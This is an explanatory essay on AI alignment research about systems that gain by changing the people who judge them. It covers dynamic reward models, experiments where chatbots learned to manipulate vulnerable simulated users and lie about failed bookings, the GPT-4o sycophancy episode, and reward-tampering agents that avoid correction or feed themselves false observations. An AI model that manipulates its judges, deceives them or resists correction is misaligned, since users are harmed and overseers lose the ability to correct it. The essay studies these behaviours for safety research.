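# Evaluating AI behavior by people's judgments from before the AI influenced them

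## Why would an AI gain from changing the person who judges it?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgment. A recommender system, the software that picks what appears in a social media feed, learns from clicks. A chatbot learns from people who read its answers and mark the better one. Developers use these clicks and marks as proxies for things that are harder to measure, such as whether the content was worth anyone's time or whether the answer was true.

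An AI's outputs reach the people who judge it. Someone who uses a feed or a chatbot for a year may develop different tastes, beliefs and standards, and will then judge by those. A system can therefore raise its score either by producing what the person already approves of or by moving the person toward approving of what it produces. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people want, have proposed a family of designs that fix the judgment in place before the AI can affect it. What those designs must achieve depends on where the gain from changing a person comes from, which a little mathematics can show.

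### Rewards, policies and horizons

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $\langle S, A, T, R\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of actions open to the AI. The transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to each such step. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the AI chooses its action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

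$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of future steps whose rewards count. At $H = 1$, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and researchers call such a system myopic. A longer horizon lets a policy give up some reward now for a larger reward later. Long tasks require this trade-off, and so does any plan that puts effort into changing someone's mind.

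In a video game, the reward function can be the score. Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers learn one from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Recommender systems often use clicks as the reward. In both cases, the mathematics uses a single fixed reward function $R$, so it can't represent changes in the person who judges.

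### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made that room with the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta\rangle$$

The new symbol $\theta$ is the person's evaluative state, meaning everything in them that affects how they rate an event, and $\Theta$ is the set of such states. The transition rule becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so a single action can change both the world and the person. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can rate the same event low in one state and high in another.

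$\theta$ includes a person's beliefs and moods as well as their preferences, because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if run on that person today, and such methods cannot cleanly separate what people want from what they believe or feel. For example, a method that assumes people are competent will infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a related distortion, in which reward functions mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. So an AI that deceives its judge about what it has done changes $\theta$, just as one that alters the judge's values does. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, and they see value in modeling beliefs separately, but they expect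 that much of the mixture will be hard to separate.

Once $\theta$ can move, "maximize the reward" is no longer a complete instruction, because someone has to choose which $\theta$ grades each step. Three choices matter most here. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the number that $R_\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. Real-time reward grades each step by the person as they are at that step:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$$

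Final reward grades every step by the person as they are at the end:

$$U_{FR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$$

Initial reward grades every step by the person as they were at the start:

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript on $\theta$. Each has a rough counterpart in practice, though Carroll and colleagues draw these parallels only under simplifying assumptions. Rewarding a recommender for each click is close to real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. A developer who learns a user's reward model once and then trains a chatbot against it over long simulated conversations is optimizing something like initial reward.

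Treating $\theta$ as part of the state of the world would give an ordinary MDP, but it would not settle which of a person's views should count. A person can begin a step in one evaluative state and end it in another, and people also hold views about how an AI should treat them at times when they will think differently.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man called Bob, who starts out with no wish to see conspiracy theories. At every step, the AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. The outside world never changes, so the AI's actions affect only Bob's mind. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist. We assume doing nothing is worth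 0.

Under real-time reward, Bob scores the first exposure −100 because he is still his original self. If the horizon is one step, the AI does better to leave him alone. The first exposure changes Bob so that he welcomes later ones and scores each +100. Over two steps the total is therefore 0, the same as for leaving him alone, and over three steps it is +100, so the AI gains by influencing him. In general, constant exposure over $H$ steps earns $100(H-2)$.

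| Steps | Exposure, real-time reward | Exposure, final reward | Exposure, initial reward | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | −200 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 | −300 | 0 |

Inaction is set to zero for convenience, and the three-step result also holds for other values. In a companion example with the same structure, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and leaving her on the couch is worth 10 per step. If inaction were also worth 10 per step in Bob's case, influence would still score higher over three steps, 100 to 30.

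Under final reward, the AI gains from the first exposure. That exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and as a conspiracy theorist he grades it at +100. The objection he would have raised beforehand isn't counted. Under initial reward, the original Bob grades every exposure at −100, so the best policy at any horizon is to do nothing.

A defender of real-time reward could answer that if the later Bob truly values the content at +100 each time, the AI has benefited him overall. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the two Bobs' numbers together treats them as if they were on the same scale. If the original Bob could foresee the totals, he could make his objection grow with the horizon until influencing him no longer increased the total reward. The later Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and the escalation would never end. I would therefore not base a moral verdict on the exact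 totals, but they do show which policy the training would reward.

### How far the horizon matters

Bob's three steps are an instance of a more general result. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for DR-MDPs with two evaluative states, no randomness, and a change that the AI can cause but nobody can undo. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy could earn without it. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person. The AI gives up a fixed amount of reward once to change the person, then earns the higher average for the rest of the horizon, so the gain exceeds the loss if the horizon is long enough.

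A small increase in the length of an interaction can be enough to make cultivating influence worthwhile for an AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI adviser that sends one message per round to a person who repeatedly faces the same two-way choice. For one setting of the parameters, the optimal adviser never cultivates influence in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The level of influence at which the adviser stops cultivating more rises with the weight on future rounds. It is 1/3 when each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before, and 8/9 when the factor is 0.9.

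Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to influence Bob under real-time reward, but it encourages clickbait. A misleading headline wins a click immediately and leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so a myopic system should choose it every time, whereas a system with a longer horizon would count the lost trust. Final reward, as the table shows, favors influence even at a single step. No horizon is safe for every kind of influence, which is a reason to look at who does the grading instead.

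### Incentive, action and accident

An AI has an incentive to influence a person when, given its scoring rule and the world it operates in, changing that person's preferences or judgments would raise its score. This incentive can exist without any system acting on it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call an event an instrumental goal, meaning a goal worth pursuing as a means to reward, only if the agent can cause the event and the event would increase the reward. A weak recommender that never finds the sequence of posts that would change a user's preferences will leave them unchanged, even if changing them would have raised its reward. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, though they leave open whether that takes advanced causal reasoning.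 Trial and error can reinforce a sequence of posts that happens to change users' preferences, even if nothing in the system resembles a plan to do so.

An AI can also change people when its reward doesn't depend on doing so. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Its actions may well shift someone's views, but the shift adds nothing to its score. Their definition still counts this as an incentive, because it requires only that every optimal policy make the person develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. They chose this broad definition deliberately, because a harmful side effect harms people whether or not it raises the AI's score. Using a different judge can directly address incentives in the narrower sense, where the change itself must raise the score, but accidental changes need separate treatment.

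### Reading a causal influence diagram

Working out totals by hand is impractical for a real product, though it is feasible for Bob. A causal influence diagram gives a quicker test. It is a graph whose arrows never form a loop, with squares for the AI's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow marks a possible causal effect. A dotted arrow into a square marks information that the AI has when it decides.

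In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a causal graph of a recommender system. One arrow runs from the posts the system shows to the user's clicks, because people click on what they see. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from opinions to clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks through the direct arrow and leave opinions alone, but it can also earn reward by showing posts that change the user's opinions and, through them, the user's clicks.

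*MONA* (2025), a paper on training with short horizons, restates a general rule from earlier work about diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram admits an incentive to control some variable $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. If no such path exists, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, so the diagram can rule it out. If one does exist, some choice of numbers would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not, because an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one. The diagram alone therefore can't show that a design has the incentive.

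Bob's case illustrates the rule. Under real-time reward, the first action affects Bob's evaluative state at the second step, and that state helps determine the second reward, so the path exists once the horizon reaches two. With two steps, influencing Bob brings no net gain, so the path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. Under final reward, the path exists with just one step, because Bob's state after the action is used to evaluate the action. Under initial reward, Bob's mind affects the rewards only through $\theta_0$, which was settled before the AI did anything. His later states have no arrow to any reward, and they can't affect the rewards indirectly because nothing else in his world changes.

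That suggests a remedy simpler than predicting every way an AI might influence people, which is to keep the person's changed judgment from affecting the AI's training score. The AI may still influence the person, but the score comes from a pre-influence judgment, either an evaluation the person gave before the AI's action could affect them or an estimate of the one they would have given.

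## Has training on people's reactions produced such influence?

When an AI's actions can affect the mind of the person judging it, training can in principle reward the AI for influencing that person. The evidence on whether training has produced such influence comes from experiments with simulated users, two companies' reports on their own chatbots, and records of real conversations.

A good rating does not by itself show that a chatbot influenced people, because it may only have told them what they already wanted to hear. Relying on people's earlier judgments may do little to prevent such flattery. For example, a smoker who hopes to hear that one more cigarette is harmless would have approved of that answer in advance.

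### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Simulated recommender systems had already learned to shift their users' preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried a similar experiment with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of their tests, and trained it on feedback from users played by other language models.

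In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from such unpaired labels, to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from about 128,000 openings in four settings.

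| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Apparent success, since users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that the user would try it |
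| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Only some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their urges while giving everyone else sound advice. In the main version, background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When users differed only in their favorite color, the chatbot still learned that those who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue were not. When the openings were identical, it had to probe during the conversation,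 and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was reliably best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies about completed bookings, but the chatbot began steering users away from booking at all. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors. Even a judge outside the conversation,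 which the chatbot had not influenced, could overlook subtle steering.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and for toxic language often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behavior in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the tests would have been falsely reassured.

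Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good. The researchers were reluctant to treat this as evidence that the model intended to manipulate users, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

The users were all simulated, and parts of the setup were artificial, since the booking tool always failed and risky choices reliably turned out well. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users like the simulated ones would be enough for the result to matter. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

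The simulation is weaker evidence of lasting changes in values. Williams and colleagues called the behavior "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" suited deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. In therapy talk and politics, the simulated users already wanted the answers they got, so they would probably have approved of them beforehand too. The booking lies gave users a false belief, which they would presumably have rejected if told the truth in advance. The advice setting comes closest to changing the user who does the judging, because the chatbot's reply changed what the user did, and the user's experience then changed the later ratings.

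Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly, so the experiment did not test the theory that longer horizons strengthen the incentive to influence. They expect better training methods to make any manipulation more effective.

### Two deployed chatbots

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been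 limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Users' immediate approval, the same kind of signal used in training, also helped the update pass review. In a small trial before launch, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

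OpenAI gave no figure for the effect of the thumbs ratings alone, so its account shows only that they likely contributed to the problem. The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs or values had changed. The episode does show that a model can please its users in a trial and still behave in ways its developer considers unacceptable.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could penalize flattery that people come to regret, but a longer horizon can also strengthen the incentive to change people.

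Meta ran a more controlled comparison on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more.

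The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began closing its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. Scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. The predicted-heart score tended to be lower for refusals, even correct ones, because people seldom react warmly to them.

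Random assignment makes this good evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's behavior and earns it more approval, but not that the chatbot changed what people approve of. The reward model had learned from past reactions, so a reply scored well if it resembled replies earlier users had liked. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. People might return out of satisfaction, habit or attachment, and we can't tell which from the number who return.

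### Ratings in the moment and after acting

Ordinary conversations can show what people approve of outside an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Using Claude as the classifier, they looked for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values.

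Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. People asked for verdicts on their partners, or for messages they could send word for word, and the chatbot supplied them, usually without pushing an agenda of its own. It distorted beliefs most often by validating what the user already suspected.

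Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average when the transcript showed signs that people had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. Some of these people had sent a message the AI drafted and then written that "it wasn't me". When the transcript showed signs that people had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, and most of the people who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret.

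This comparison is between different conversations, and nobody rated the same advice both when they received it and after following it. The low ratings also partly result from the method, because the classifier often identified a distorted action or value judgment by the user's expressions of regret. People who choose to leave ratings may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the person would have rated a different answer. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Waiting for a later judgment won't expose a deception that the person still believes, though it can expose a message they regret.

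The evidence on whether training would reinforce these exchanges is more reassuring. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had a Claude model produce 32 answers to each, and picked the best with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The users apparently liked such replies, but on these artificial prompts the reward model neither favored nor penalized them.

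### Judgments made before the conversation

A direct test of pre-influence judgments would ask people how an AI should behave, let them use it, and then score it by both their earlier and later standards. The PRISM dataset contains part of the data this test needs. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described in their own words how an AI should behave, then talked with language models and rated the replies. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the descriptions and found that truthfulness was the most common request. 49% of participants asked for it, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, and others wanted expert opinion.

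In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained models on the ratings. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 of the raters back to try the models. The raters talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on ratings to an ordinary model and to one personalized through written instructions. Training on a person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. The preferred models were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

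The people in PRISM gave their ratings long before they used the new models, so those models could not have influenced the ratings. Training on the ratings still increased flattery. This is the best evidence here that recording a judgment early does not make it a good one. However, people gave the ratings after reading the replies, so a flattering reply could have swayed them. The written descriptions came earlier and might have been a stricter standard. But they averaged only about 40 words, and a person who asks for truthfulness in general may still reward flattery in a particular conversation. Showing this would require comparing each person's description with their own ratings.

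*PRISM-X* did not set out to measure whether a model had changed its users. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) came closer. It asked people to rate a conversation partner, either an AI or a human stranger, before and after talking about their feelings. People who talked with an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. The study also reports that talking with an AI shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen to do so. But people who talked with a human stranger also found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected, by an average of 1.23 points. In both groups, ratings may have changed simply because people corrected a wrong guess about a partner they had not yet met.

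## How does an agent score the future by the reward function it has now?

Under real-time reward, an AI can gain by changing the person who judges it, because the changed person scores everything that follows. Researchers encountered a starker version of this problem in programs that can rewrite their own code, where a single edit could make the reward function give any outcome the maximum score. One solution is current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent chooses each action by scoring its predicted future with the reward function the agent has when choosing, before the action can change that function.

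### Programs that can rewrite their own goals

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. Its utility function is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The program carries out a rewrite only after proving that, by its current utility function, the new code would yield more utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. It can even replace the utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better by the current one.

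*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a chess example of what such a rule prevents. An agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. If the agent scores the future with the replacement, no chess move can score higher than the command. The original function gives the command a low score, because after the replacement the agent would have no reason to win.

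An agent that judges the future by its current reward function may still damage itself. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the program may delete most of its own software. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a similar thought experiment, in which an agent is offered an enormous reward for making itself unable to choose any further actions, and an agent that maximizes utility accepts. Using the current function only stops the agent from justifying a change by the standards it would have afterward.

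In 2011, Daniel Dewey contrasted two kinds of agent. One maximizes the rewards it will receive, so it may gain by manipulating whoever gives them. The other applies a utility function to its history of actions and observations. The same year, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can modify their own programs. Their scoring rule was equivalent to one that Everitt and colleagues analyzed in 2016.

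The 2016 paper turned the chess example into theorems. In its model, the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, so a proof that the agent won't misuse the ability also covers weaker systems. Suppose first that the agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, installing the function that always returns 1 earns

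$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

No policy can earn more. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic, and its rule is real-time reward applied to a machine.

Now suppose the agent scores the whole future with its current reward function and correctly predicts how its changed self would behave. It then makes only harmless changes. Any policy it switches to will still choose the best actions by the original function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves such an agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds no matter how the agent breaks ties.

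### A snapshot that moves forward

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues set out the procedure for an agent that can predict the results of its actions. At step $k$, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the reward function now in force, $\theta_k$.
2. It predicts the future that each available policy would lead to.
3. It scores every step of every predicted future with $\theta_k$ and adds up the scores.
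4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total.
5. At step $k+1$, it starts again with whatever reward function is then in force.

The symbol $\theta$ stood for Bob's evaluative state in the conspiracy example. Here it can equally stand for the settings of a program that computes rewards. At step $k$, an agent trained on real-time reward maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$$

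while an agent that uses its current reward function maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_k)$$

In the real-time sum, the index on $\theta$ advances with $t$, so an action that changes $\theta_{k+1}$ also changes how later events are scored. The current-function sum keeps the index at $k$ for the whole forecast, and the agent can't change $\theta_k$ because it is already set when the agent acts.

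The initial-reward objective, which uses $\theta_0$ at every step, also keeps the agent's actions from changing the reward function that evaluates them. The two rules differ once the person's reward function has changed. An AI using Bob's current reward function expects three steps of exposure to total −300, so it doesn't show him the posts. If a friend then converts Bob before the second step, the AI switches to his new reward function, scores the two remaining exposures at +200 in total, and shows him the posts. An AI using initial reward would score them at −200 and not show them. Neither AI had any reason to convert Bob at the first step, because both used his original reward function then.

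The moving snapshot therefore includes changes people make for reasons of their own, but also changes caused by someone else's manipulation or, accidentally, by the AI. Removing the AI's incentive to cause a change is not a test of whether the change was good.

Updating the reward function also makes the agent's behavior less coherent. A robot rewarded for collecting rocks might push them into a goal area for several steps, receive a new reward function, and then push them all out to make room for diamonds. Researchers call an agent time-inconsistent when its later choices undo its earlier plans. It matters a great deal whether the agent takes these reversals into account when it plans.

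### Planning for a change of goal, or ignoring it

To score a long plan, an agent has to predict its own later actions. One kind of agent accurately predicts that if its reward function changes, it will later pursue the new goal. It scores that later behavior with its current function, and the score will usually be low, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals for this reason. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency. A plainer name is the preserving agent.

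In a causal influence diagram, the agent's incentive to protect its reward function follows a path from its action to its next reward function, then to its next action, and then to a later state that its current function scores. The agent finds its best plan by working backwards. It calculates what it would do at the last step under each reward function it might have by then, uses those answers to choose at the step before, and continues back to the present. It protects the quality of those later choices, as judged by its current function. The agent would have no reason to resist an edit that doubled every reward, because its choices would stay the same.

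However, if the designers discover that they wrote the wrong reward function, a preserving agent has a reason to stop them from replacing it. The 2016 paper gives two further examples. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. An agent that is supposed to explore has a reason to stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions tends to lower its expected utility.

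The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would control all its later actions and use them to pursue its current goal. That forecast is wrong whenever the reward function changes, because the agent will then use the new function. But this error means the agent predicts the same future whether or not the function changes, so it has no incentive to change the function or protect it. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-ignoring". They took the idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

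In the 2016 paper on self-modification, the same indifference is a fault, because an agent that disregards how self-modification affects its later actions has no reason to avoid damaging its own circuits and may do so. A preserving agent would try to avoid this. Everitt and colleagues conclude in the later paper that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. The case for the ignoring agent is stronger when the reward function belongs to a person, because a preserving AI would have a reason to stop that person from changing their mind.

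### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a small gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles. A robot walks around the grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

Each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the robot starts with a faulty reward function that gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the robot walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. The grid also has a tile for each setting, and walking over a tile flips that setting's sign. The designers intend the robot to let the user correct it, leave the setting tiles alone and gather diamonds.

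An optimal standard agent, which maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, makes both settings +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. An optimal preserving agent avoids the user and the setting tiles and gathers rocks. An optimal ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

An example with invented numbers shows how three forecasts of the same grid can differ so much. Suppose the grid has one rock and one diamond, and an object in the goal area earns its reward at every remaining step. The shortest route passes over the user's tile and leaves 12 steps in which a delivered object counts. Walking around the user leaves 10. If the robot avoids the user and also flips the diamond setting, it can deliver both objects in time for each to count for 8 steps.

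| Route | Standard agent's forecast | Preserving agent's forecast | Ignoring agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | +12 | −12 | +12 |
| Around the user | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Flip the diamond setting | +16 | 0 | +8 |

The standard agent flips the diamond setting because it will then receive +1 for each object at every step. The preserving agent foresees that, once corrected, it would deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under its present reward function. It therefore takes two extra steps to walk around the user. Flipping the diamond setting wouldn't help it either, because it would then deliver both objects, and the diamond would cancel out the rock under its present function.

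The ignoring agent expects to deliver the rock whichever route it takes, so it takes the quickest. On the way it meets the user, who corrects its reward function. At the next step the agent scores its options with the corrected function and goes for the diamond.

That success depends partly on where the user stands. An ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. The robot would take the shortest route to the rock and deliver it even if that route missed the user. If the route crossed a setting tile, the robot would flip the setting on its way. Designs that infer what the user intended, or what the user would have chosen without the agent's influence, can give an agent a reason to seek information.

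### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues prove their claims with causal influence diagrams. The proofs depend on leaving out three kinds of arrow, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

The reward function must be private to the agent, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Without this assumption, an agent might gain by changing its reward function, for example by adopting a more cooperative goal to persuade others to work with it. Human preferences are not private in this sense, because people act on them.

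The reward function must also be uninformative about how the world works. Once the agent knows the current state and action, learning the reward functions so far must not improve its prediction of the next state:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If this fails, a preserving agent might tamper with its reward function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful.

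Finally, the reward function must be state-based. The reward at each step may depend on the state of the world at that step, such as how many diamonds are in the goal area, but not on which reward function the agent has by then. A function that rewarded the agent for having a particular reward function would make changing the reward function part of the task.

If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a preserving agent may have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The result for ignoring agents is stronger and requires only two of the assumptions. If the reward function is private and state-based, an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it at all. The function doesn't have to be state-based if the agent also assumes, when forecasting, that its later self won't observe later reward functions, and so expects to learn nothing from them.

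Everitt and colleagues expect that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how far each one holds. A developer could easily miss the assumptions, score every forecast with the current function as the procedure requires, and still build an agent with a reason to change its judge.

### A fixed function can still receive false information

Even when all three assumptions hold, the agent may be able to deceive the reward function. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Since a reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of those observations, it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose that it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box. Ring and Orseau show that it will start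 using the box, at the latest, once the probability it gives to the box's existence exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an agent that expects an average of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's design would not prevent this. The proof protects the program's utility function but not the reward signals that the function adds up.

Everitt and colleagues build the same problem into a second version of their gridworld, where the robot can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function still gives +1 per diamond, but it counts diamonds that don't exist. One remedy they analyze, from Hibbard, applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that tapes up a picture can still keep track of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's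 beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets accurate evidence about the task.

A human judge has the same weakness. Copies of the simulated users from before the conversation would presumably also have approved of the chatbot's false booking claims if they had seen only what the users saw.

### Training methods that lean each way

The procedure assumes an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world, and many systems learn without one. Two standard learning methods show how the difference between preserving and ignoring might arise anyway. Both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. SARSA, named for the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action, moves its estimate toward

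$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning moves its estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a)$$

which uses the best next action by the agent's own estimates, even if the agent then does something else.

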